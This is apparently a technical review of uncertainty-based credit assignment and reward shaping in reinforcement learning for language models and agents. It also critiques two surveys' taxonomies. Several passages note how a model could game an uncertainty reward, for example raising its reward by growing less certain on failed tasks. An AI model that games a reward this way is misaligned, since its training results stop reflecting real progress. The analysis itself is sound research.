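A reward for a correct final answer doesn't show which part of a long output produced it. GRPO gives attempt *i* an advantage based on its reward *R*ᵢ and on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which creates a credit assignment problem. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each token in a right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If the reasoning in a wrong attempt is correct for 2,900 tokens and contains a mistake only in the last 100, training makes all 3,000 less likely.

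Having people label every step is expensive. Uncertainty signals are a cheaper substitute if the points where a model is uncertain are the ones that matter. Methods use these signals to divide an output into steps, weight its tokens, or add a term to the reward.

### Cutting where the model hesitates

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so its developer has to decide where steps begin and end, often at line breaks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced EDU-PRM, which cuts wherever the next-token entropy exceeds 1.0. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens (entropy 0.69) causes no cut, but an even choice among three (1.10) does. At each cut, the language model continues with each of its two most probable tokens, which produces a tree of solutions. Each step's label depends on whether the solutions that pass through it reach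 the right answer, so nobody has to judge the steps.

The 72-billion-parameter EDU-PRM correctly judged 88.4% of solutions to MATH problems, compared with 87.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a strong public model trained on far more step-level data. EDU-PRM also beat two earlier methods that Cao and colleagues retrained on the same data and base models. But EDU-PRM generates its training solutions by branching, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where solutions are divided into steps.

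*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the chosen token instead of entropy, and divides solutions into steps at the least probable 2% of tokens. It labels a step as good if any of a model's eight completions from that point is correct. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among the most likely tokens whenever a Mistral model had low confidence. This raised the Mistral model's accuracy on MATH500 from 25.0% to 26.8%, compared with 27.6% for Math-Shepherd, an earlier reward model with the same base model. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 77.3% with AdaptiveStep and fell to 75.7% with Math-Shepherd. A larger AdaptiveStep reward model reached 28.6% on MATH500 and 79.5% on GSM8K.

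Reward models may not need to score at uncertain positions. When the trained models picked the best of 64 solutions, one version reached 90.2% accuracy scoring at five random positions and 90.5% at low-confidence positions. The other reached 87.0% and 85.8%. This comparison varied where the models gave scores, not where their training data was cut into steps. EDU-PRM and AdaptiveStep were also both tested on choosing outputs, so their results don't show whether a policy would learn more from steps cut this way.

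### Training only on high-entropy tokens

Most tokens in a reasoning trace are nearly certain. In about a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, found that half had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth had one above 0.672. They therefore kept the updates from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch and discarded the rest. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the drift penalty and skips problems on which all attempts have the same result. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

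| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens clearly reduced accuracy. Part of that result follows from the mathematics of the update. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, prove that the expected squared size of a token's gradient, measured on the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities, is

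$$1-\sum_v p(v)^2$$

This is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and 0.02 for a 99-to-1 choice. Nearly certain tokens therefore have little influence even in ordinary training, so discarding them removes less than 80% of the training signal even when they make up 80% of the tokens.

### Giving confident steps more weight

*Harnessing Uncertainty* treats the same formula as a flaw, because a confident, correct step gets little reinforcement while an uncertain one can cause a large, noisy update. Its method, entropy-modulated policy gradients (EMPG), is for agents, and a step is one round of reasoning and acting. EMPG averages the token entropy over each step and rescales it within the batch to a value *h*ₜ from 0 to 1. The step's advantage becomes

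$$A_t=A\,\frac{e^{-kh_t}}{\text{batch average of }e^{-kh}}+\zeta e^{-k'h_{t+1}}$$

where *k*, *k*′ and ζ are settings. With *k* = 1 and a batch of just two steps, one with *h* = 0 and one with *h* = 1, the confident step gets a weight of 1.46 and the uncertain one 0.54. Confident steps therefore get more reinforcement in successful runs and a larger penalty in failed ones.

On ALFWorld, EMPG raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from 65.6% to 73.7% when added to GRPO, and from 80.8% to 88.1% when added to DAPO. The 7-billion-parameter version gained less, 3.7 points with GRPO and 1.6 with DAPO. On search tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO averaged 62.0%. EMPG's weights alone raised this to 63.7%, its bonus alone to 64.2%, and both together to 65.3%.

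EMPG averages entropy over a whole step, while the rule of training on high-entropy tokens uses the entropy of each token, so the two may not conflict as much as they seem to. If a 100-token step has five tokens with an entropy of 2 and the rest are near zero, its average is only about 0.1. EMPG could count the whole step as confident, while the token rule would train on just those five tokens. The tasks also differ, and EMPG's main experiments don't include the reverse weighting.

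The last term in the formula is a bonus for any action that leads to a confident next step, even in a failed run. The bonus is based on the assumption that confidence is a sign of progress, but an agent that keeps repeating a useless action can be confident too. It also adds a small amount of the same confidence reward that caused collapse when used alone.

MCPO, a newer method from *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changes direction depending on the outcome. It measures the gap between the two highest token probabilities. Entropy can be high even when one token is much more likely than any other. If one token has a probability of 90% and a hundred others have 0.1% each, the entropy is 0.79, which is higher than for an even choice between two tokens. The gap is about 0.90 in the first case and 0 in the second.

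MCPO gives close calls, where the gap is small, up to four times the weight of clear ones when the advantage is positive, and as little as a quarter when it is negative. It therefore reinforces difficult choices most in successful attempts and penalizes confident choices most in failed ones. For example, if three tokens have gaps of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, their shares of the advantage in a successful attempt are 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the average. In a failed attempt, the order is reversed.

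Over five training runs with MiniCPM5-2B, MCPO raised average accuracy on competition mathematics from 29.4% under GRPO to 36.0%. But the average answer also grew from 1,208 tokens to 3,275, and across the ten runs of both methods, accuracy correlated with length at 0.87. The two largest gains came where GRPO had produced unusually short answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the improvement came from better credit assignment or longer reasoning. The same doubt applies to training on the top 20% of tokens, which lengthened answers for all three models.

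### Adding uncertainty to the reward

Multiplying an advantage by a positive weight changes how much each token counts, but a successful attempt still gets reinforcement and a failed one still gets a penalty. Adding a term to the reward can change which attempts training favours. The general form is

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\beta f(u)$$

where *u* is an uncertainty signal and *f* increases with it. A positive β makes uncertainty a bonus, and a negative β makes it a penalty. With *f*(*u*) = 0.8, a failed attempt earns 0.16 at β = 0.2 and −0.16 at β = −0.2.

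*SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward for successful agent runs unchanged and gives failed runs a smaller reward that rises with the agent's uncertainty. It combines entropy, the probability of the top token and the gap in probability between the top two tokens into one score per token, then averages the scores over each step. Later steps count more toward the score for the whole run. The method assumes that an uncertain failure was useful exploration. But if every attempt at a task fails, the agent can increase its reward just by becoming less certain.

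The baseline, GiGPO, already gives separate credit to each step. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SELAUR raised success from 67.6% to 76.6% on WebShop, but only from 88.3% to 89.1% on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld scores are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, in which case the gain would be one additional task solved. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.4 points on WebShop and 2.3 points on ALFWorld. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

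They also tried the opposite sign, penalizing uncertainty in failed runs. This version scored 75.4% on WebShop, nearly matching the bonus's improvement, but its 85.2% on ALFWorld was below the baseline. The WebShop result is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty should be a bonus.

ISPO, a method from June 2026, changes the sign with the outcome. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, add two terms to the outcome reward *R*ₒ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

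$$R=R_o+0.5\,(2R_o-1)\,D+0.1\,R_{\text{token}}$$

*D* measures how much the reasoning raises the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If that average is −1.1 without the reasoning and −0.1 with it, *D* is 1, which adds 0.5 to the reward for a correct attempt and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for an incorrect one.

The token term covers only critical tokens. These are among the 10% with the highest entropy in the attempt, and training must also have changed their log-probability by at least 0.3. In right attempts, the term is their average log-probability, so it rewards confidence. In wrong attempts, it is the average of

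$$H_t-\max(0,\;0.3-H_t)$$

which rewards entropy and adds a further penalty when entropy is below 0.3.

This design responds to a pattern in ordinary training. Average entropy at critical tokens started near 1.6 in both right and wrong attempts, but it fell faster and ended lower in the wrong ones, meaning the model became more confident at these tokens when it was wrong than when it was right. The right and wrong attempts may come from different problems, so this doesn't show that the model is more confident in its wrong attempts at a given problem. The pattern fits the earlier finding on tool use, where rewarding correct decisions also made a model confident in its wrong ones.

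On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ISPO averaged 55.4% across five mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. Chen and colleagues took the baseline scores from other papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Their comparisons between versions of ISPO are more informative. Treating right and wrong attempts alike lowered the average to 48.0%, and removing the extra penalty for low entropy lowered it to 51.7%.

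ISPO also provides a training signal when all attempts at a problem have the same result. About a quarter of GRPO's batches had no signal for this reason. The risk is that GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If half of the attempts earn 1.00 and half earn 1.02, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had been wrong and half right. When all attempts have the same result, the model's own probabilities therefore determine the whole update.

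| Method | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPG weights | More credit for confident steps | More blame for confident steps | Updates from uncertain steps are mostly noise |
| MCPO | More credit for close calls | Less blame for close calls | Close calls decide the outcome |
| SELAUR | No change | Bonus for uncertainty | Uncertain failures are useful exploration |
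| ISPO token term | Bonus for confidence | Bonus for uncertainty | Confidence should follow correctness |

*ERR+* (2026) instead rewards the change in entropy as the model resolves its uncertainty. An uncertain step can still be worthwhile if it leads to a clearer one, but the model may also settle on a wrong answer.

### Decisions and choices of wording

Most of these methods assume that uncertain tokens are real decisions, and some evidence supports this. In the Qwen3-8B traces, the tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Raising the sampling temperature only at high-entropy tokens also worked much better than raising it only at the others. In AdaptiveStep's programming data, comments contained 80% of the low-confidence tokens but only 19% of all tokens, and most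 of those comments planned the next lines of code.

Other analyses found less meaningful tokens at high entropy. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mainly formatting symbols and terms such as "sqrt" and "times". Words such as "But" and "Wait" were common among the lowest-probability tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found both planning words and fragments of formulas at high entropy.

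A change in total entropy is also ambiguous. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates entropy over solution strategies from entropy over ways of writing out each strategy. Suppose a model has two equally likely strategies and four equally likely wordings for each. The total is 3 bits, 1 for strategy and 2 for wording. It falls to 1 bit if the model settles on one wording per strategy, which is harmless, but only to 2 bits if the model abandons one strategy and keeps all four wordings of the other.

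In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", during training. In Qwen models, the variety of these phrases grew while average token entropy fell. Planning tokens had higher entropy than the rest, but routine tokens were far more numerous and largely determined the average.

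Filters can remove some of the noise in token entropy. *ARES* (2025) counts a high-entropy token only if it is on a fixed list of reasoning words. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) measures entropy over whole sentences instead. This gave better branching points than token entropy, even when the token-based points were required to be far apart.

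A more direct test, used in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), is to swap the token, generate several continuations from each alternative, and compare the results. If "company" and "company's" lead to the same results, the choice between them affects only the wording, however high the entropy. Running this test on every token during training would take a lot of compute because it needs many extra continuations.

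Low-entropy tokens can still be important. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that some of them were confident errors. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy would not correct these errors directly, whereas EMPG and MCPO would give them a larger share of the penalty for a failed attempt.

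## Testing the classifications against the methods

The survey by Zhang and colleagues pairs each method's uncertainty signal with the mechanism that signal controls. Lin and colleagues instead tag papers by source of uncertainty, method family and stage of an agent's work. These classifications are useful if they describe methods correctly, separate methods that work differently and have room for new ones.

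### Do the listed methods act on uncertainty?

Zhang and colleagues define an active signal as an uncertainty estimate that changes what the system does next. A method doesn't meet this definition if it has no uncertainty estimate or doesn't use it to change what the system does. The table compares eleven of the survey's entries with the methods they describe.

| Method | Signal and mechanism in the survey | How the method compares |
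|---|---|---|
| UALA | Uncertainty of the answer; tool call above a threshold | Matches |
| UnCert-CoT | Entropy or probability gap; threshold for step-by-step reasoning | Matches |
| RLSF | Confidence; automatic preference pairs | Matches |
| EDU-PRM | Token entropy; division into steps | Matches |
| CISC | Length-normalized probability; weighted vote | Matches, but P(True) was the best of its four signals |
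| Bayesian reward models | Spread over plausible weights; penalty in reinforcement learning | Tested the penalty only for choosing among finished answers |
| URM | Reward variance; penalty in the training objective | Mainly removes uncertain examples from training |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | Expected information gain; policy that often needs reinforcement learning | Searches at run time, without training |
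| SMARTAgent | Internal uncertainty score; trained policy | Has the policy but no such score |
| UProp | Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps; propagation along the run | Mostly a score, though one test used it to choose among finished results |
| SAUP | Entropy at each step; combination into one score | A score with no action |

The survey's entries for UALA, UnCert-CoT, RLSF, EDU-PRM and CISC are accurate, but some of its comments on these methods are less so. For example, UALA checks its uncertainty again after a search, so the criticism that it trusts its tools blindly is inaccurate. This check won't catch every false web page, however.

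The survey also warns that CISC relies on well-calibrated confidence, and it advises developers to work on calibration. But the best-calibrated signal in the CISC experiments saved the fewest traces, so better calibration might not improve the votes.

The survey rates Uncertainty of Thoughts as hard to implement on the mistaken grounds that it requires a full reinforcement-learning loop. The method uses information-gain scores to search through possible questions and answers. These scores are called rewards, which may explain the confusion. The mistake would mislead someone planning a budget, because the method's main expense is the model calls for that search.

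The survey's guide for developers recommends adding up uncertainty after each step and comparing the total with a limit before an expensive or irreversible action. SAUP would meet the definition if this control mechanism were added, but the SAUP experiments didn't include it.

The survey also covers four works on reasoning from 2025 that have a weaker link to uncertainty:

- **s1** sets a token budget. It ends the reasoning at the limit, or adds the word "Wait" if the model tries to finish too soon. It treats confident and doubtful traces alike, so it has no uncertainty signal.
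- **TokenSkip** scores how important each token is, removes the less important ones from reasoning traces and trains a model on the shortened versions. A token can be unimportant in a right answer or a wrong one, so this isn't an uncertainty signal either.
- **BRiTE** trains a model to write reasoning that makes a known correct answer more probable. It uses the model's probabilities, but they measure how well the reasoning supports an answer that the training data supplied. This is a borderline case.
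- **ThoughtTerminator** estimates how hard a question is, sets a token budget to match and makes the model answer when the budget runs out. It defines difficulty by how often models get a question wrong, so its estimate is an uncertainty signal in a broad sense.

All four methods affect how long a model reasons or what its reasoning looks like, so they fit the survey's subject, but only ThoughtTerminator clearly meets the survey's definition.

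The survey's preprint also has some citation errors. Its guide cites a paper on preference optimization as the source of UnCert-CoT. For Laplace-LoRA, the technique behind the Bayesian reward models, it cites "LoRA Without Regret", a blog post about ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The reference list includes *Agentic Confidence Calibration* twice, with different years. These errors don't change the classification, but they make it harder to check.

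Lin and colleagues' reading guide, which lists each paper once by pipeline stage and type of method, also has problems. It correctly places the study by Xuan and colleagues under tool use and stated confidence. But it lists Matsnev's work in the sampling group under retrieval and memory, although Matsnev's agent states its uncertainty instead of drawing several samples. The same group includes SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that detects false statements by comparing samples, even though Lin and colleagues say elsewhere that the method needs no external resources. Jia and colleagues' system, which can answer, retrieve or decline, appears under calibration, where a reader interested in declining might not look.

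The guide puts each paper in one place, but the released data can give it several tags, so these errors may not affect the survey's counts. If they do, the largest cell in the survey's table of stages and families, sampling applied to retrieval, includes some papers that don't involve retrieval.

### Do the categories separate different methods?

The three domains in Zhang and colleagues' survey (reasoning, agents and reinforcement learning) overlap. TRUST uses uncertainty to train an agent's decisions about tools, and SELAUR uses it to reward an agent's failed runs, so both belong under agents and under reinforcement learning. PROUR also belongs under both, and it uses three signals, each for a different purpose. Disagreement about the user's goal triggers a question, remaining doubt triggers a fact check, and information gain serves as the reward for the model that writes the questions.

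A single row for PROUR would either omit two of these or list all three signals and all three uses without showing which signal goes with which use.

Some of the survey's categories separate methods that are nearly the same. The survey lists confidence maximization and entropy minimization as different kinds of intrinsic reward and gives RENT (Prabhudesai et al.) as an example of the first. But RENT's reward is negative entropy, so maximizing confidence here means minimizing entropy.

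Other categories would put opposites together. Besides the bonus and the penalty for uncertain failures, Zhang and colleagues tried a third reward for SELAUR. It gives failed runs nothing and reduces the reward *r* for each step of a successful run according to that step's uncertainty *u*:

$$\tilde r=r\,e^{-u}$$

When *u* = 0.5, a step in a successful run keeps 61% of its reward. This version encourages the agent to be confident when it succeeds, whereas the bonus encourages doubt when it fails. The survey could list all three under "token uncertainty" and "reward" in its columns.

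"Token uncertainty" is also too broad a label for the signal. On WebShop, success was 67.6% without any uncertainty reward, 72.7% with entropy alone and 76.6% with all three of SELAUR's measures. With only the gap between the top two token probabilities, it fell to 63.3%. These are single runs, so the exact differences may not replicate, but a method's results can clearly depend on which measure it uses, and the label doesn't specify that.

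All three axes in Lin and colleagues' scheme mix different kinds of category. For example, the stage axis lists parts of an agent, such as retrieval and memory, alongside a way of working (multi-step reasoning) and a type of system (coordination of several agents). The axes also overlap, since a paper about uncertainty passed between agents must also have the multi-agent tag, though only 12 of the 23 papers with that tag study such uncertainty. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the axes are independent.

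Their source axis depends partly on how each paper uses its terms. In PROUR, Li and colleagues swap the usual aleatoric and epistemic labels, and they describe theirs as practical labels for where the missing information is. Tagging the paper by its wording could therefore give the opposite result from tagging it by the formula. Labeling uncertainty by whether the user or the outside world has the missing information would avoid this problem, and the agent would also know where to look.

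The method axis unexpectedly lacks a family for probes of a model's internal activations. An agent that stops when a probe predicts failure could be tagged for abstention but not for the probe.

Although this axis mixes estimation with control and training, Lin and colleagues explain how to separate them by reading their three axes as four dimensions:

| Dimension | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
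| Type of uncertainty | The aleatoric and epistemic tags |
| Origin and part of the system | The other three source tags and the pipeline stage |
| Estimator | The first six method families, from stated confidence to propagation |
| Response | Abstention and deferral, or training |

This reading separates the estimator from the response, but it would leave the response blank wherever the original tags didn't record one. That would happen for an agent that searches when its sampled answers disagree, for a weighted vote, and for a rule that ends a reasoning trace early because the answer looks settled.

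They rejected a separate response axis partly because it would contain only two families, but the number of families depends on how finely they divided the responses. Searching, voting, stopping, asking a question and discounting a reward are all responses to uncertainty, and the mechanism column in Zhang and colleagues' survey could include each of them.

Their other reason, that estimation and response are hard to separate, is stronger. A conformal abstention rule can still be divided into a score and a cut-off, but training is harder to divide because acting on the signal can change the model that produces it.

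### Do methods from 2026 fit?

Ten methods from 2026 provide a test of both schemes. Neither survey made the placements below. They are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Signal and action | Domain (Zhang and colleagues) | Family; stage (Lin and colleagues) | What both leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Thinking | Confidence in a trial answer; two stopping thresholds | Reasoning | Conformal prediction; single-turn | What the guarantee covers |
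| CoDE-Stop | Level and trend of confidence; stops settled or unstable traces | Reasoning | Token probability; single-turn | When in the trace the doubt arose |
| TRUST | Perplexity gap between right and wrong decisions; reward weight | Agents, reinforcement learning | Token probability, training; tool use | Whether training changes the signal |
| PROUR | Disagreement between goals and doubt within each; asks, checks or acts | Agents, reinforcement learning | Sampling, abstention and deferral, training; tool use | The burden on the user |
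| Matsnev's method | Stated vagueness of the request; asks | Agents | Stated confidence, abstention and deferral; planning | The burden on the user |
| SURE-Act | Predicted success, cost and critical errors; takes the best-scoring action | Agents | Abstention and deferral; tool use | Whether the agent can undo the action |
| AUQ | Stated confidence; records doubts and reflects | Agents | Stated confidence, propagation; memory, multi-step reasoning | When in the run it reflects |
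| HTC | Token probabilities over the run; no action | Agents | Token probability, propagation; multi-step reasoning | That the score comes after the run |
| SELAUR | Three token measures; bonus for uncertain failures | Agents, reinforcement learning | Token probability, training; multi-step reasoning | Whether training changes the signal |
| ISPO | Entropy and log-probability of critical tokens; reward that depends on the outcome | Reinforcement learning | Token probability, training; single-turn | Whether training changes the signal |

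Classifying by signal and action fits these methods well. Nine of the ten have both, and HTC's action is correctly left blank because it only produces a score. Classifying by domain works less well, because three of them fall under two domains.

Every method also fits at least one family in Lin and colleagues' scheme. The scheme's six stages are of little use for classifying Conformal Thinking, CoDE-Stop and ISPO, because these methods work on a single answer and the stages describe agents. Of the 120 core papers, 25 single-turn papers and 7 papers on agents in general also fall under none of the six stages.

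### Timing and guarantees

Methods with the same kind of guarantee can do different things. Wang and colleagues compare Conformal Thinking with two other methods that limit the risk of error in reasoning. PAC Reasoning (2026) decides whether to use a reasoning trace at all. Thought Calibration (2025) ends a trace when a probe predicts that the current answer matches the one the model would eventually reach. Conformal Thinking ends a trace when the answer looks right or the question looks too hard.

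Lin and colleagues' conformal family could show that all three methods have a statistical guarantee, but not what the guarantee covers. Thought Calibration predicts whether the answer will change, and a stable answer can be wrong. A developer who wanted a limit on wrong answers could easily choose the wrong method from such a list.

Conformal Thinking also shows that a method's signal needn't be fixed. The developer supplies several candidate signals. On the calibration questions, the procedure looks for combinations of signal and threshold that keep the estimated risk below the chosen limit, then picks the one that wastes the least reasoning. For the upper threshold, which stops traces that look solved, the waste is

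$$J=\frac{\max(0,\;t-t')}{T}$$

where *t* is the step at which the system stops, *t*′ is the first step with a right trial answer and *T* is the maximum number of steps. If the trial answer is first right at step 10 of a possible 40 and the system stops at step 18, it has wasted 20% of the budget. In the experiments, no signal was the most efficient at every risk limit. The entry in the signal column could therefore change with the developer's tolerance for error, while the action stays the same.

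### Actions that can't be undone

Lin and colleagues don't include how easy it is to repair the damage from a mistake among their axes, although it affects which kind of control is suitable. For irreversible actions, they point to shields, a technique from safe reinforcement learning. A shield checks each proposed action against a formal safety rule and replaces any action that would break it.

A shield works even if the agent is confidently wrong, because it doesn't use the agent's confidence. But it requires a model of the environment and a rule precise enough for a program to check. A program could check "don't send a payment without approval" but not "reason correctly". Lin and colleagues suggest using a shield to prevent the worst damage and uncertainty estimates to catch errors that no rule can specify in advance. They found little work that combines the two.

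A table that lists only uncertainty signals and actions would leave out the shield, which may be the most important safeguard in such a system.

### Signals that training can change

Using a signal as a reward can change what it measures, as happened with confidence rewards. Late in training, the agent's entropy stayed higher with SELAUR's combination of uncertainty measures than with the other combinations. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as broader exploration. But SELAUR rewards the agent for being uncertain when it fails, so entropy could stay high even if the agent was exploring nothing useful.

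PROUR's decisions about when to ask or check facts avoid this problem because Li and colleagues freeze the model that estimates the uncertainty and train only the model that writes the questions. PROUR and SELAUR would both get the "training" tag in Lin and colleagues' scheme, but only SELAUR's training rewards the agent for changing its own uncertainty signal.

### Which parts will last

The distinction between signal and action is likely to last because it is much older than language models. Lin and colleagues compare agents with partially observable Markov decision processes, a framework from the 1960s for acting when the true state of the world is hidden. The decision-maker keeps a probability distribution over states and uses it to choose an action. One action is to gather more information, and decision theorists call the expected benefit of doing so the value of information. The classical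 methods assume a known model of how the world responds, which language-model agents usually lack, but the separation between belief and action doesn't depend on having that model.

The boundaries between domains will probably become outdated sooner, since methods such as TRUST, PROUR and SELAUR already cross them. Counts of papers become outdated even sooner. Lin and colleagues found almost no work on uncertainty in agents from before 2024 and rapid growth in 2025 and 2026, but their search ended two months before PROUR appeared.

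Sparse cells can stay useful for longer if someone checks them. One covered training a small agent to imitate a larger one while preserving its uncertainty estimates. In a separate search, Lin and colleagues screened 21 papers and read seven in full. One of the seven, BOND, transferred a larger model's estimates to a smaller one, so the cell wasn't empty. But none of them tested whether the smaller agent's confidence in the success of its own runs was calibrated. The gap was therefore real, but narrower than it first appeared.

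The ten placements suggest a few extra fields, which are an inference from these cases and not part of either survey. Each entry would describe one link between a signal and an action, so PROUR would have three entries. Conformal Thinking's upper threshold and SELAUR would look like this:

| Field | Conformal Thinking, upper threshold | SELAUR |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Confidence in a trial answer | Three measures of token uncertainty |
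| Action | Ends the trace | Raises the reward for uncertain failures |
| Timing | During a reasoning trace | During training |
| Reversible? | Yes, the system can resume the trace | Only by returning to an earlier version of the model |
| Guarantee | Limits the share of questions with a confident wrong answer, if new questions resemble the calibration set | None |
| Does the method train the signal? | No | Yes |

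More fields would also take more work to fill in and leave more blanks. A method's description usually makes clear its timing and whether it trains its own signal. Reversibility is harder to record because it depends on where someone uses the method. For example, a rule for calling tools may control a web search in one system and a bank transfer in another.
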